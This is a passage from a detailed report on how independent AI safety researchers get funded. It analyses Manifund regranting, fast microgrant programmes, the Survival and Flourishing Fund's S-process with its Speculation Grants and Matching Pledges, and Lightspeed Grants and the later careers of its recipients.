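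The annual budgets matter even more for how far ahead a researcher can plan. A regrantor can fund the same project again, and Becker funded the website AI Digest four times in the 2025 cycle. But nobody can promise next year's money before Manifund has raised it, and the regrantors change. Hubinger, Kidd, Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg funded Timaeus in August 2023, but only Kidd and Abramovitch made any grants in the 2025 cycle. A researcher who had relied on one of the other two would have had to find a new funder.

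### A grant worth 53 times its price?

Manifund's proudest example is the $143,000 that those four regrantors gave Timaeus. Timaeus started as a project planned to last six months and later merged into Resolution, an alignment lab that won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund asks what the early grant would be worth if donors owned shares in a project's impact, as investors own shares in a company.

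Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. That is about 53 times what Timaeus raised, so $143,000 would have grown to about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total. The stated assumptions are that all donations in a year count as one funding round and that each year's donors buy the same share of the impact.

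Twenty percent is a guess, though a reasonable one given that Manifund thinks roughly half the founding team came from Timaeus. The $160 million is also less solid than it looks. As NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports, $52 million of it depends on Resolution meeting hiring targets and compute requirements. The result moves a lot with these choices:

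| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Count only the $108 million without conditions | 36 | $5.2 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 10 percent instead of 20 | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Let later donors dilute earlier ones | 27 | $3.9 million |

The last row is calculated as if donors in 2024, 2025 and 2026 had each bought a fifth of the project. In a company, each such sale would shrink the first investors' stake by a fifth, so three sales would leave them with about half of it. Manifund's version doesn't dilute earlier donors. That might make sense if each year's donors bought only that year's impact, but then it is unclear why the 2023 donors should have any claim on a grant made in 2026.

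None of these corrections makes the grant look bad, and 27-fold would still be remarkable. But the multiple doesn't measure the value of finished work. A start-up's price goes up because investors expect profits, while a charity's grant is money it is about to spend. A bigger grant means that a funder expects good work, but it doesn't show that the work has been done well. Paul Christiano's renewal scheme also priced research in hindsight, but he asked what the finished research was worth to him.

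Manifund's measure favours projects that turn into organisations with large budgets, which many independent researchers don't want to run. By that measure, Bloom's six months of funding had no return, because he took a government job instead of raising another round. Long's $7,200 for five weeks would have grown about 278-fold if Eleos's $2 million counted as the next round, mostly because he had asked for so little. A theorist who lived on $30,000 a year and solved an important problem in the fourth year would show no growth.

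This matters because it is more than a way to celebrate. Manifund suggests that donors look at who has earned the best returns when they decide where to give. Chen would also like successful projects' later funders to pay back the early ones. That would reward quick decisions and end the real problem of funders waiting for one another. But it would also encourage regrantors to look for founders whom Coefficient Giving will want to fund in three years.

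Early money can be valuable without any of this. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that Manifund's support let the group start months earlier than it otherwise could have. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn, perhaps partly because of the regrantors' public comments. The $143,000 seems to have bought a few months' head start and a better chance with SFF.

Chen's team asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank past grants in retrospect, and took most of the other successes that Manifund lists from the top of that ranking. Examples selected this way show that regranting can fund successful work, but not whether it does better than a committee. Testing that would require comparing the outcomes of all of Manifund's 2023 grants with those of people who received similar sums from LTFF that year.

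### The plan for 2026

Manifund set a minimum of $2 million and a target of $5 million for 2026. The minimum would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start. With $5 million, 15 proven regrantors would get $200,000 each and 20 newer ones would get $50,000 each. Those budgets total $4 million, presumably leaving $1 million for top-ups.

Manifund later published a wish list of 34 people, some of whom had not yet agreed, and hoped to give each of them $50,000 if it reached the $2 million. Bloom and Long are both on it. More of the field would then have access to someone with a budget, which should help people whom the existing regrantors don't know. But $50,000 covers just one six-month stipend at LTFF's median, with about $21,000 left over. Supporting one theorist for a year at that rate would take more than a regrantor's whole budget, so most will sensibly make small grants instead.

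Manifund also wants employees of AI companies to become regrantors and fund part of their own regranting budgets. Many of its best regrantors have worked at these companies, and some employees now have a lot of money to give away. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 could join as a self-funded regrantor. Many wealthy donors give through donor-advised funds, accounts that mostly pay registered charities. The main attraction of joining is that Manifund can receive this money and pass it on to an individual.

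These regrantors often understand technical work better than any foundation does, but they work for the companies whose systems the research is about. A researcher hoping for a second grant might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses a regrantor's employer. This would be less of a worry if money came from staff at several companies and from people outside those companies.

It is unclear whether the programme reached its minimum. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts $7.05 million in donations to about 167 projects from January to 1 November, but that total covers the whole platform, with no separate figure for regranting. It seems to include $2.77 million from one other donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so researchers can't assume that regrantors control the full amount.

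More could follow. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of safety money to the AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), which also asked how badly safety funding would suffer if the companies lost 80 percent of their value. One person Chen consulted got an estimate from Claude of a 10 percent chance of such a crash within two years, but would have guessed higher. Regranting is especially exposed to such a crash because Manifund raises the money year by year, increasingly from people whose wealth is in those companies.

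### Other quick money

Several small, fast programmes appeared or grew in 2026. The months in this table are how long each grant would last if all of it went on living costs at LTFF's median rate.

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to decide | Months of living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao's microgrants | $10,000 | No published figure | 2 |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Up to 4 |
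| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average | 4 to 42 |
| grantmaking.ai | $30,303 on average | One round, closed in July | 6 |
| Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | About a week | 5 to 31 |

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, launched his programme the same day he asked Manifund for help with the logistics. Manifund reports that he had made ten grants, mostly for technical safety work. He asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and said he was tired of the way academics write grant applications. The programme lasts two months, during which applicants face minimal pressure to make their ideas easy for a funder to evaluate.

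By contrast, Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson (2022), in *AI Safety Microgrant Round*, offered microgrants mainly for projects that bring people into the field, to avoid complex evaluations. This is reasonable for tiny grants, since a week spent understanding a proposal could cost more than the grant. A funder like Gao avoids long evaluations by accepting that many of his guesses will be wrong.

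grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million with three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The average award would cover six months, but only 33 of 581 applications succeeded, or just under 6 percent. LTFF accepted 19 percent even during its funding shortage. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so many of the rejections probably had more to do with money than with doubts about the work.

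The Falcon Fund, Abramovitch's own $500,000 programme on Manifund, seems better suited to paying for someone's time. By late September it had made five grants worth $140,000, an average of $28,000 each.

BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, made by far the most grants. Its first 77 rapid grants totalled just over $50,000 and mostly paid for computing time and access to AI models, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. By November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each.

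BlueDot's career transition grants can cover a year or more, and the decision comes almost as fast as a regrant, but the grants are for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Someone who has already spent three years on an alignment problem has made that move, and may do better with the GTR AI Safety Fund. A German investor launched the fund in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It accepts individuals at any career stage, says it funds people rather than set projects, and aims to give a first response within 21 days. It has not published its grant sizes.

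## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process decide, and whom does it suit?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a panel of evaluators, called Recommenders, to judge the same applications over the same few months, whereas Manifund's regrantors each decide alone with a separate budget. Software then turns the Recommenders' estimates into one list of grants. SFF calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

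The money comes from Jaan Tallinn. He was a founding engineer at Skype and later led early investment rounds in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic (Shapira, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, 2026). SFF gave out about $2 million in late 2019. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million, well above its own estimate of $10 million to $20 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of this as funding for work on AI.

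### From application to payment

SFF accepts the same application form all year. Charities and companies can apply directly, but a researcher working alone must first have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor.

The application form is also a request for a Speculation Grant, a fast grant that a single trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed a place in the next round. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and Speculators had until 6 May to approve them, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

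Twelve Recommenders then review the applications. Six belong to the Main Track, three to a smaller track on using AI to support freedom, and three to another on using AI to support fairness. Any Recommender can evaluate any application in the round.

For each project, a Recommender estimates how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. These estimates form a curve called a marginal value function. In SFF's early rounds, a Recommender drew the curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and how sharply the curve bent in between.

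These curves favor applicants who can use a lot of money. Suppose a Recommender values the first dollar for a researcher at 10, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. If the Recommender's next best option is worth 5, the researcher gets $50,000. If another researcher's first dollar is worth the same, but they have a believable plan for $200,000, they would get $100,000. Someone who only wants to cover rent and food for a year may get less than someone who plans to hire.

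The Recommenders discuss the projects in several meetings and change their curves as they learn more. They can't make changes after the last meeting. Tallinn draws curves too, but his show how much he values letting each Recommender direct more of his money. The software can simulate many ways of dividing the money among the Recommenders. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, and he can always make grants that the process did not endorse.

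How much Tallinn trusts each Recommender greatly affects how much money that Recommender directs. In 2025, the three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each. The six on the Main Track averaged about $2.5 million, and the three on the Fairness Track only $0.6 million. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. Some of the gap may also reflect how the Recommenders valued the applications. An applicant was much better off with a strong supporter on the Freedom Track than with one on the Fairness Track.

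### Taking turns

Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF Recommender in four rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the Recommenders take turns giving money to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. The software makes these allocations for them, using their curves.

Suppose Recommenders A and B can each direct $40,000, in steps of $20,000. A values the first three steps of funding for project X at 7, 6 and 5, while B values X at zero. Both value the first three steps for project Y at 6, 5 and 4.

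| Turn | Best options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | X at 7, Y at 6 | $20,000 to X |
| B | Y at 6, X at 0 | $20,000 to Y |
| A | X at 6, Y at 5 | $20,000 to X |
| B | Y at 5, X at 0 | $20,000 to Y |

Each project gets $40,000, although B would have given X nothing. If the software averaged the scores first, X would score 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and Y would still score 6, 5 and 4. The $80,000 would then fund three steps of Y and one of X, giving Y $60,000 and X $20,000.

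One convinced evaluator is therefore enough, as long as Tallinn gives that evaluator money to direct. If he let A direct $20,000 and B $60,000, X would get $20,000 and Y $60,000 when the evaluators took turns, the same amounts as under averaging.

B might give X a zero because it seems useless or because it seems dangerous, and the turns come out the same either way. B can try to persuade A or Tallinn not to fund X, but can't vote against it. In 2025, the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant.

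The 2025 round also gave some weight to the average opinion through a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Its curves average those of all the Recommenders, giving each equal influence. If it had $20,000 to direct in the example, it would choose Y, bringing Y's total to $60,000 and leaving X's at $40,000. In the actual round, it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. This included $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation.

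### Whom the 2025 round funded

Many of the 2025 grants seem to have had narrow support. Of the 88 recommendations SFF lists, 46 drew at least 90 percent of their money from one track, and 30 of those drew all of it. The Freedom Track supplied 97 percent of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and 99 percent of the $1 million for PIBBSS, which brings people from other sciences into alignment research. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing to either organisation.

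The table combines the Recommenders in each track, so it can't show whether a single person was responsible for any of these grants. MIRI's result may also be due to the rule that Recommenders can't direct money to organisations where they have a conflict of interest, since two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI.

Only four of the 88 recommendations are clearly for research led by one named person, not counting a grant to Angelina Wang's laboratory at Cornell University. These four come to about $1.28 million, less than 4 percent of the total. They are for James Payor, John Wentworth, his collaborator David Lorell, and the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, whose grant is for a research programme.

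| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Eisenstat's programme | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |

None of the three relied on a single supporter. All got substantial amounts from both tracks, and 12 to 25 percent of each grant came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, compared with a tenth of the money overall. The S-process can fund applicants whom few recommenders support, but the theorists it funded in 2025 were fairly popular with the panel. SFF doesn't publish the names of applicants it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how many theorists had one supporter and still got nothing.

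These are large sums for research by individuals. At the rate LTFF paid Wentworth in 2022, $258,000 would last about 17 months, not counting his sponsor's fee. All three grants are for general support, so they don't tie the money to a named result.

By default, SFF's 2026 grants require recipients to release their intellectual property openly. SFF makes exceptions, for example for tamper-detecting hardware that might work less well if its design were public. A researcher whose results might help companies build more powerful AI would be wise to ask for an exception before accepting a grant.

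SFF keeps applications more private than Manifund does. It can show them to its advisers, evaluators and interested funders, but says it won't share them further without permission. So a theorist with an unusual idea can explain it fully to the evaluators without publishing it first.

### Money before the round ends

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is longer than many stipends last. Speculation Grants can fund researchers for some of that wait. A Speculator can decide within a week but has no deadline, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

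SFF later subtracts the early grant from whatever the round recommends. Wentworth's Speculation Grant was $200,000, so the round added only $58,000. More than three quarters of his money therefore came from the Speculator's quick decision. Lorell's Speculation Grant was $130,000 of his $230,000, while Eisenstat's was only $20,000 of $593,000.

Recipients keep the early grant even if the Recommenders like the project less than the Speculator did. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 from a Speculator, and the round's later recommendation was $85,000. The institute kept the full amount and got nothing more. Seven of the listed recipients got a total of $590,000 more from Speculators than they would have got from the round.

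The median Speculation Grant, among recommendations that list one, was $40,000. That would support one person for about eight months at LTFF's median rate, or most of a round. But many went to organisations with several people to pay, so those grants would have run out much sooner.

SFF says that over 95 percent of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant, which applicants could easily misread as the share of all applicants who get one. The figure leaves out applications that were never evaluated. Suppose 500 people apply, 200 get Speculation Grants, and the Recommenders add five more applications directly, as the rules allow. Almost 98 percent of the 205 applications in the round would have a Speculation Grant, but only 40 percent of applicants would have received one. These numbers are invented, and the real share of applicants who get a grant could be higher or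 lower.

A researcher usually has to convince a Speculator before any Recommender will look at the work. There were about 40 Speculators in early 2025, with a combined budget of around $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). Eighteen have made their names public, and at least five of those (Andrew Critch, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor, Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) have worked at MIRI, which was known for years for mathematical theory. A theorist therefore has a better chance of finding an expert reader here than at most funds.

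### What Speculators gain from a good guess

Speculators don't earn money from their grants, but good grants can give them larger future budgets. SFF records an "impact future" for each grant, which it settles after the next round's Recommenders judge the project.

In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to the Beta Institute, leaving her with $150,000. In the next round, her grant is judged to be worth as much as $33,000 would be if every dollar of it were as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has decided to add three times the total value of the Speculators' grants, measured this way, to their budgets. Alice therefore gets $99,000 and can now direct $249,000.

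Now suppose Alice gives the $50,000 to a theorist whose work baffles the Recommenders, and they judge the grant to be worth only $5,000. She gets back $15,000 and has $165,000 left. The theorist may still prove right five years later, but Alice has already lost $84,000 of potential influence.

Speculators also compete with one another. Tallinn sets the total for topping up budgets, and SFF divides it according to the value each person's grants are given in the round. If everyone else makes better guesses, Alice gets a smaller share even though her own grants are as good as before.

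The scheme also favours small grants, because it counts the first dollars recommended for a project, and each further dollar is worth less. If several projects do equally well in the round, Alice does better with two grants of $25,000 than with one of $50,000. A Speculator who mainly wants a bigger budget therefore has little reason to pay a lone researcher for two years.

SFF designed this scheme to reward people for spotting good projects early, and it should do so if the Recommenders judge well. But the settlement comes within about a year, which is too soon to tell whether most theoretical research was worth doing. Alice can improve her result by guessing what the next panel will find convincing, much like a Manifund regrantor who wants to look good by the next budget.

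SFF tells Speculators that they may back projects that are unlikely to do well in the S-process. But a grant that the Recommenders judge poorly can hurt the reputations of both the Speculator and the recipient, and shrink the Speculator's budget. Wentworth's $200,000 grant shows that a Speculator will sometimes give a large amount to one researcher, but he was already well known, which made the Recommenders' reaction easier to predict.

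### Pledges that depend on other donors

In 2025, SFF started making some of its recommendations as Matching Pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The pledges came to $9.71 million, about 28 percent of the total. SFF wanted recipients to depend less on a single source and hoped to encourage other donors.

The recipient chooses a deadline and a matching rate of up to 4. To claim all of a $100,000 pledge, the recipient must raise $400,000 from others at a rate of 0.25, $100,000 at a rate of 1, or $25,000 at a rate of 4.

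Choosing a pledge improved an application's standing in the S-process, because the algorithm counted the good that the outside money would do. A lower matching rate requires more outside money, so it presumably helped more. Four organisations, including FAR AI, chose a rate of 0.25. At that rate, FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000.

All the recipients in SFF's pledge table would together need to raise about $15.4 million from other donors to claim $8.83 million. The other $0.88 million in pledges began as Speculation Grants. This requirement is a small burden for an organisation that expects to raise the money anyway, and the extra funding helps. MIRI and PIBBSS had much more at risk, because everything they got beyond their Speculation Grants was a pledge that matched outside donations dollar for dollar. To claim their full pledges, MIRI needed to raise $1.39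 million by the end of 2025 and PIBBSS needed $994,000 by June 2026.

None of the three researchers in the table had a Matching Pledge. A lone researcher rarely has donors ready to give, and looking for them takes time away from research. Seeking donors would also increase the pressure to produce something recognisable, since ordinary donors usually know less mathematics than the Recommenders. Researchers can decline pledges, but they then compete with applicants who accepted them and got the boost.

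SFF offers some help with finding donors. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that SFF recommended other donors make, beyond what Tallinn was funding. A theorist on that list could show a donor that other people had looked at the work and wanted to fund more of it.

### Thirty hours for 200 applications

Turn-taking protects unusual projects only if somebody on the panel has time to understand them. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 panel had more than 200 applications to consider after the Speculators had filtered out others. SFF asks Recommenders for about 30 hours of work, including meetings, which is an average of about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz felt very short of time even though he already knew many of the applicants.

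SFF has added a preliminary evaluation round, and better AI tools helped in 2026. But Mowshowitz says the procedures made Recommenders go over every application several times, often to little purpose. He still views the process positively overall, though he thinks it is under a lot of strain.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, by another Recommender from the same year, is harsher. It calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and Recommenders. It still rates the funding decisions as moderately good, and guesses that they produced over half the value a better system could get from the same budget. This is one person's impression, but the writer had just seen the process up close and had little reason to flatter it.

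Lack of time favours applicants the Recommenders already know. After his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz listed what would get an applicant more money, including asking for a lot, having a story of impact that evaluators could easily recognise, and knowing insiders. He didn't think all of this was good. In 2026, he wrote that the general part of his 2021 account still seemed highly relevant.

Competition has become much stiffer since then. Zvi struggled to find enough worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. In 2021, a strange project with one mild supporter had a fair chance because the supporter had money left over. If A in the earlier example discovers a third project worth 9 and then 8, A spends the whole $40,000 on it and X gets nothing, even though A likes X as much as before.

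A theorist therefore needs a panel member who thinks the work is among the best uses of money in the round. Wentworth and Eisenstat could rely on people who had followed their research for years. A newcomer with an equally good idea has to explain it to someone who will spend only a few minutes reading, and most such attempts probably fail.

### Planning around one round a year

From 2020 to 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran two main rounds a year. Since then it has run one a year, sometimes with extra rounds for special subjects. The totals below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, its list of recommendations.

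| Year | Main rounds | Total, including special rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | 1 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9 million |

The total for 2023 includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants. Even excluding that money, SFF gave out about a quarter less in 2024 than in 2023. The total rose again in 2025.

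A single annual deadline makes timing more important. Someone who applied on 23 April 2026, one day late for the main round, could still get a Speculation Grant. But if the next round follows the same calendar, they would have to wait about 17 months, until September 2027, for the main recommendations.

Even successful applicants may have little time before they need to apply again. For the 2026 round, SFF planned to announce its main recommendations in September and fund them before the end of the year, but it's unclear whether it kept to that schedule. If the money arrives in late December and the next deadline is again in April, a researcher who needs funding for the following year has about four months to do something worth reporting. Holders of six-month LTFF stipends had roughly the same amount of time before reapplying.

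The researcher on an SFF grant has more money left at that point, and could skip the April deadline if the grant covers two years. Two years at LTFF's median rate would cost $115,500. Each of the three 2025 grants was well above that, so a grant of that size would be enough for a researcher with modest costs. At Wentworth's LTFF rate of $15,000 a month, two years would cost $360,000, more than SFF recommended for him. He would have to apply again after a few months or hope for another Speculation Grant.

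Reapplying means starting again with a partly different panel of Recommenders and often different rules, and SFF warns that past funding doesn't guarantee a recommendation. In 2026 the Main Track panel included Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a show about AI risk. According to *Open Thread 428* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the blog's writer also helped evaluate applications. Both follow AI closely, but someone whose 2025 grant depended on persuading a specialist might have had to make the case quite differently to them.

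The change of panel can also help, because a researcher whom one group didn't understand may find a supporter in the next. But it makes renewal harder to rely on, since an SFF grantee has only the current grant and a chance to apply again.

The next grant will probably also depend on Tallinn. Shapira describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Chen suspects that he is heavily exposed to AI company valuations. Manifund's money is similarly exposed, so a researcher funded by both could lose much of that support if those valuations crashed.

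For now, the S-process suits established researchers who have a sponsor, some savings and a reputation among the people SFF tends to choose. They can get much more than a normal stipend and spend it on whatever they think is important. It is a poor choice for someone whose money will run out in three months, unless a Speculator acts quickly.

Researchers without a sponsor can now apply to Lightcone Commons, the platform distributing much of LTFF's remaining money. It uses the S-process, and its application has only four questions. Mowshowitz was an evaluator in its first round, which was expected to give out about $20 million. Evaluators can concentrate on the subjects they know, ignore the rest, and recommend people who haven't applied. Lightcone Commons pays them 2 percent of the money they direct.

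This could give unusual research a more careful reading than SFF's panel has time for. But evaluators earn more by directing more money, and their fee is the same for one grant of $500,000 as for ten of $50,000, which take much more work. The platform has decided its first grants and expected to finish a second round in January 2027, three months after the first. If it keeps up that pace, rejected researchers won't have to wait a year to reapply.

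## What did Lightspeed Grants change, and what became of it?

In June 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to spare applicants long forms, months without a reply and the search for a sponsor. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had made grants for LTFF and SFF for more than five years, and thought he could improve both the decisions and the way funders treated applicants.

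In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) complained that existing funders could take months to answer, often without any update. Donors also held back to see whether someone else would pay for a project first, a habit he called "donor-chicken". Someone with a small idea might wait months for money to test it, then, if the test went well, wait months again for money to continue.

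### A form that one person could fill in

Lightspeed accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. The application form was supposed to take one to two hours and required a plain description of the project and a very rough budget. Applicants could edit it after submitting it, and Lightcone ran weekly video calls for people who kept putting it off. Applicants in a hurry could request an answer within 14 days, while the rest would hear in 30 to 60 days, around the start of August.

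Much of Lightspeed's design came from SFF. Jaan Tallinn was again the main funder, about five evaluators drew value curves much as SFF's Recommenders did, and SFF's Speculators made the fast grants from their existing budgets. But none of the evaluators had served in SFF's previous round or would serve in its next one, so different people evaluated anyone who applied to both programs. SFF set its grant amounts after Lightspeed had set its own, to avoid paying for the same thing twice.

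The biggest change for researchers working alone was that they could apply without being backed by a charity. If a successful applicant needed a fiscal sponsor, Lightspeed could provide one, Hack Club Bank. SFF now expects a lone researcher to have a sponsor before applying.

The short form didn't remove all the paperwork. Lightspeed told people who would live on a grant to request the full cost of paying themselves, including self-employment tax. One reader objected that working this out could take much longer than two hours. Habryka agreed that it could be tricky and told people to apply anyway. Applicants also faced slight legal pressure to make their work legible. Lightspeed told one that it could simply pay a salary, as long as the US tax authorities could see enough public benefit in the work.

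### Six hundred requests in a bad summer

Lightspeed started with a budget of $5 million and received about 600 requests, totaling roughly $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximums. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and LTFF. He guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

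The round eventually recommended $9.62 million. If the other evaluators broadly shared Habryka's standard, this was between a third and two thirds of what deserved funding. Even with unlimited money, he would have refused at least four fifths of the money requested. The shortage of money therefore explains why many good applicants got nothing, but it doesn't explain most of the rejections.

Other funders had the same problem. In July, John Wentworth, who was living on an LTFF grant, wrote *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For years, grantmakers had told him they had money left over and too few promising people to fund. Within a month or two, he was hearing the opposite. He relied mostly on word of mouth, but people from FAR AI and LTFF replied that they could use more money too. One commenter blamed FTX, whose grants had drawn many people into the field before the exchange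 collapsed. Those people were now applying to the remaining funders.

Others in the discussion thought that the scarcest thing was grantmakers' time. They compared LTFF with Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving:

| AI safety grants in 2022 | Number | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 53 | $239,000 | Over $70 million |
| LTFF | 135 | $19,000 | About $5 million |

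If checking a stranger who wants $10,000 takes about as long as checking a known organisation that wants $1 million, a foundation with few staff will choose the organisation. Independent researchers could also be at a disadvantage because the funders willing to consider small grants had the least money. Wentworth suggested asking for less, and expected training grants for newcomers to make much less sense to grantmakers while the funding shortage lasted.

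### Was it fast?

JJ Hepburn, who had applied to both SFF and LTFF, later wrote that he thought it unwise to name a fund after speed, which every other funder was bad at, and odd to use the S-process in a programme meant to be quick. He said the decisions had taken much longer than expected but were still fairly quick overall.

Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-process. He said both programmes used Speculation Grants, the quickest funding method he knew of. He also said that Lightspeed told all applicants within two weeks whether they would get a Speculation Grant, and announced its main decisions at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

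An email from that summer casts some doubt on the first of these claims. On 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, Lightspeed told more than 200 people who had asked to be considered for both a fast grant and the main round that the time for fast grants was over. Any of them who had not already received an answer had waited more than two weeks. SFF's published list for that autumn also shows Speculation Grants only for organisations and teams, so there is little sign that the fastest money reached people working alone.

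According to the same email, final decisions would come around 14 August and payment by the end of the month. Someone who applied on the last day would have waited 39 days for a decision, between LTFF's median of 29 days and mean of 54. Someone who applied on the first day would have waited 68 days, so Habryka's description of the timelines as "mildly extended" and Hepburn's memory of a delay are both fair.

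Hepburn said he minds a late answer more than a slow one, because the harm comes from the uncertainty. A researcher who knows that the answer will come in mid-August can decide in advance when to start looking for a job. By that measure, he thought Lightspeed did far better than LTFF, even with the delay. But at least one applicant, whose email of 8 August bounced, was still wondering months later whether he had been rejected.

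### Enough for a year

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists 95 Lightspeed grants. Fifty are listed with a person's surname. These went to 48 people (one received three) and totaled $3.87 million, or 40 percent of the money. They ranged from $1,000 to $404,200, with a median of about $51,000. The table shows how long each would last one person at LTFF's median rate.

| Would last | Grants | Total | Look like AI research support |
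|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 16 | $184,000 | Not counted |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | $548,000 | Not counted |
| 1 to 2 years | 13 | $1,065,000 | 9 |
| 2 years or more | 8 | $2,075,000 | 5 |

The last column excludes grants whose titles suggest something other than research, such as a conference, a lawsuit or a campaign to pause AI. The roughly fourteen grants that remain could each plausibly have paid for a year or more of one person's research. The list doesn't include durations, and some of the larger grants may have paid for several people or for computing.

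Even if only ten of the fourteen are right, Lightspeed made more grants of this kind than Manifund's regrantors did in fifteen months or SFF did in its much larger 2025 round. Opening the form to individuals seems to have changed who got funded.

The first tranche was $5.67 million. Lightspeed then raised more money and reversed some rejections, which brought the total to $9.62 million. Twenty-seven of the 95 recipients, including four of the fourteen researchers, got nothing from the first tranche. A late grant is better than none, but someone short of money may have taken other work by the time it arrives.

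### Five recipients, two or three years on

James Payor received one of the largest research grants, with $210,000 in the first tranche and $56,000 in the second. The total would have lasted more than four and a half years at LTFF's median rate, or nearly 18 months at the $15,000 a month that LTFF once paid Wentworth.

Payor next appears in SFF's 2025 round, where a Speculator gave him $210,000, the same amount as his first Lightspeed tranche. The panel later recommended $202,000, so he kept the $210,000 and got nothing more, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both the Main and Freedom Tracks backed him, and almost a third of the recommendation came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Lightspeed and Speculation grants total $476,000, or about two years and eight months at Wentworth's rate.

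Payor still seems to be working independently. On his website, Payor (2026) describes his research directions, including how people could know that an AI system will keep aiming at something valuable as it is scaled up. This work is hard to judge from outside. In a forum comment about a proof concerning programs that cooperate, Payor wrote that he thought there was something important in it but hadn't had much success explaining why. That is one comment about one idea, but it suggests that Lightspeed's evaluators and SFF's panel were willing to fund someone whose work can be hard to explain.

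The list gives only surnames for the others, so some of these matches are inferred from the name and subject. The $88,000 grant for "Thibodeau Alignment Research" very probably went to Jacques Thibodeau. His forum profile (jacquesthibs) still listed him as an independent researcher in May 2026, though people often forget to update such profiles. He has also helped start Coordinal Research, which builds tools to automate alignment research and sought early funding through Manifund. Its first $10,000 would have covered about two months of one person's living costs.

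The $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" probably went to Joseph Bloom, the Manifund grantee who later joined the UK AI Security Institute. All of his Lightspeed money came in the second tranche.

The other two grants went towards organisations. A grantee named Bos received $30,000 for Catalyze Impact, and one named Campos received up to $325,800 for SaferAI. In 2025, SFF recommended $74,000 for Catalyze Impact and $311,000 for SaferAI. SFF didn't name the people who run them in its announcement.

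One of the five still seems to be independent, one is somewhere between independence and running an organisation, one has a job, and two had grants for projects that became established organisations. None of the five has clearly left the field. These five are very weak evidence about the other 43 recipients, because they were easy to trace through later grants, profiles and jobs in AI safety. Somebody who went back to ordinary software work in 2024 would not have appeared in those sources.

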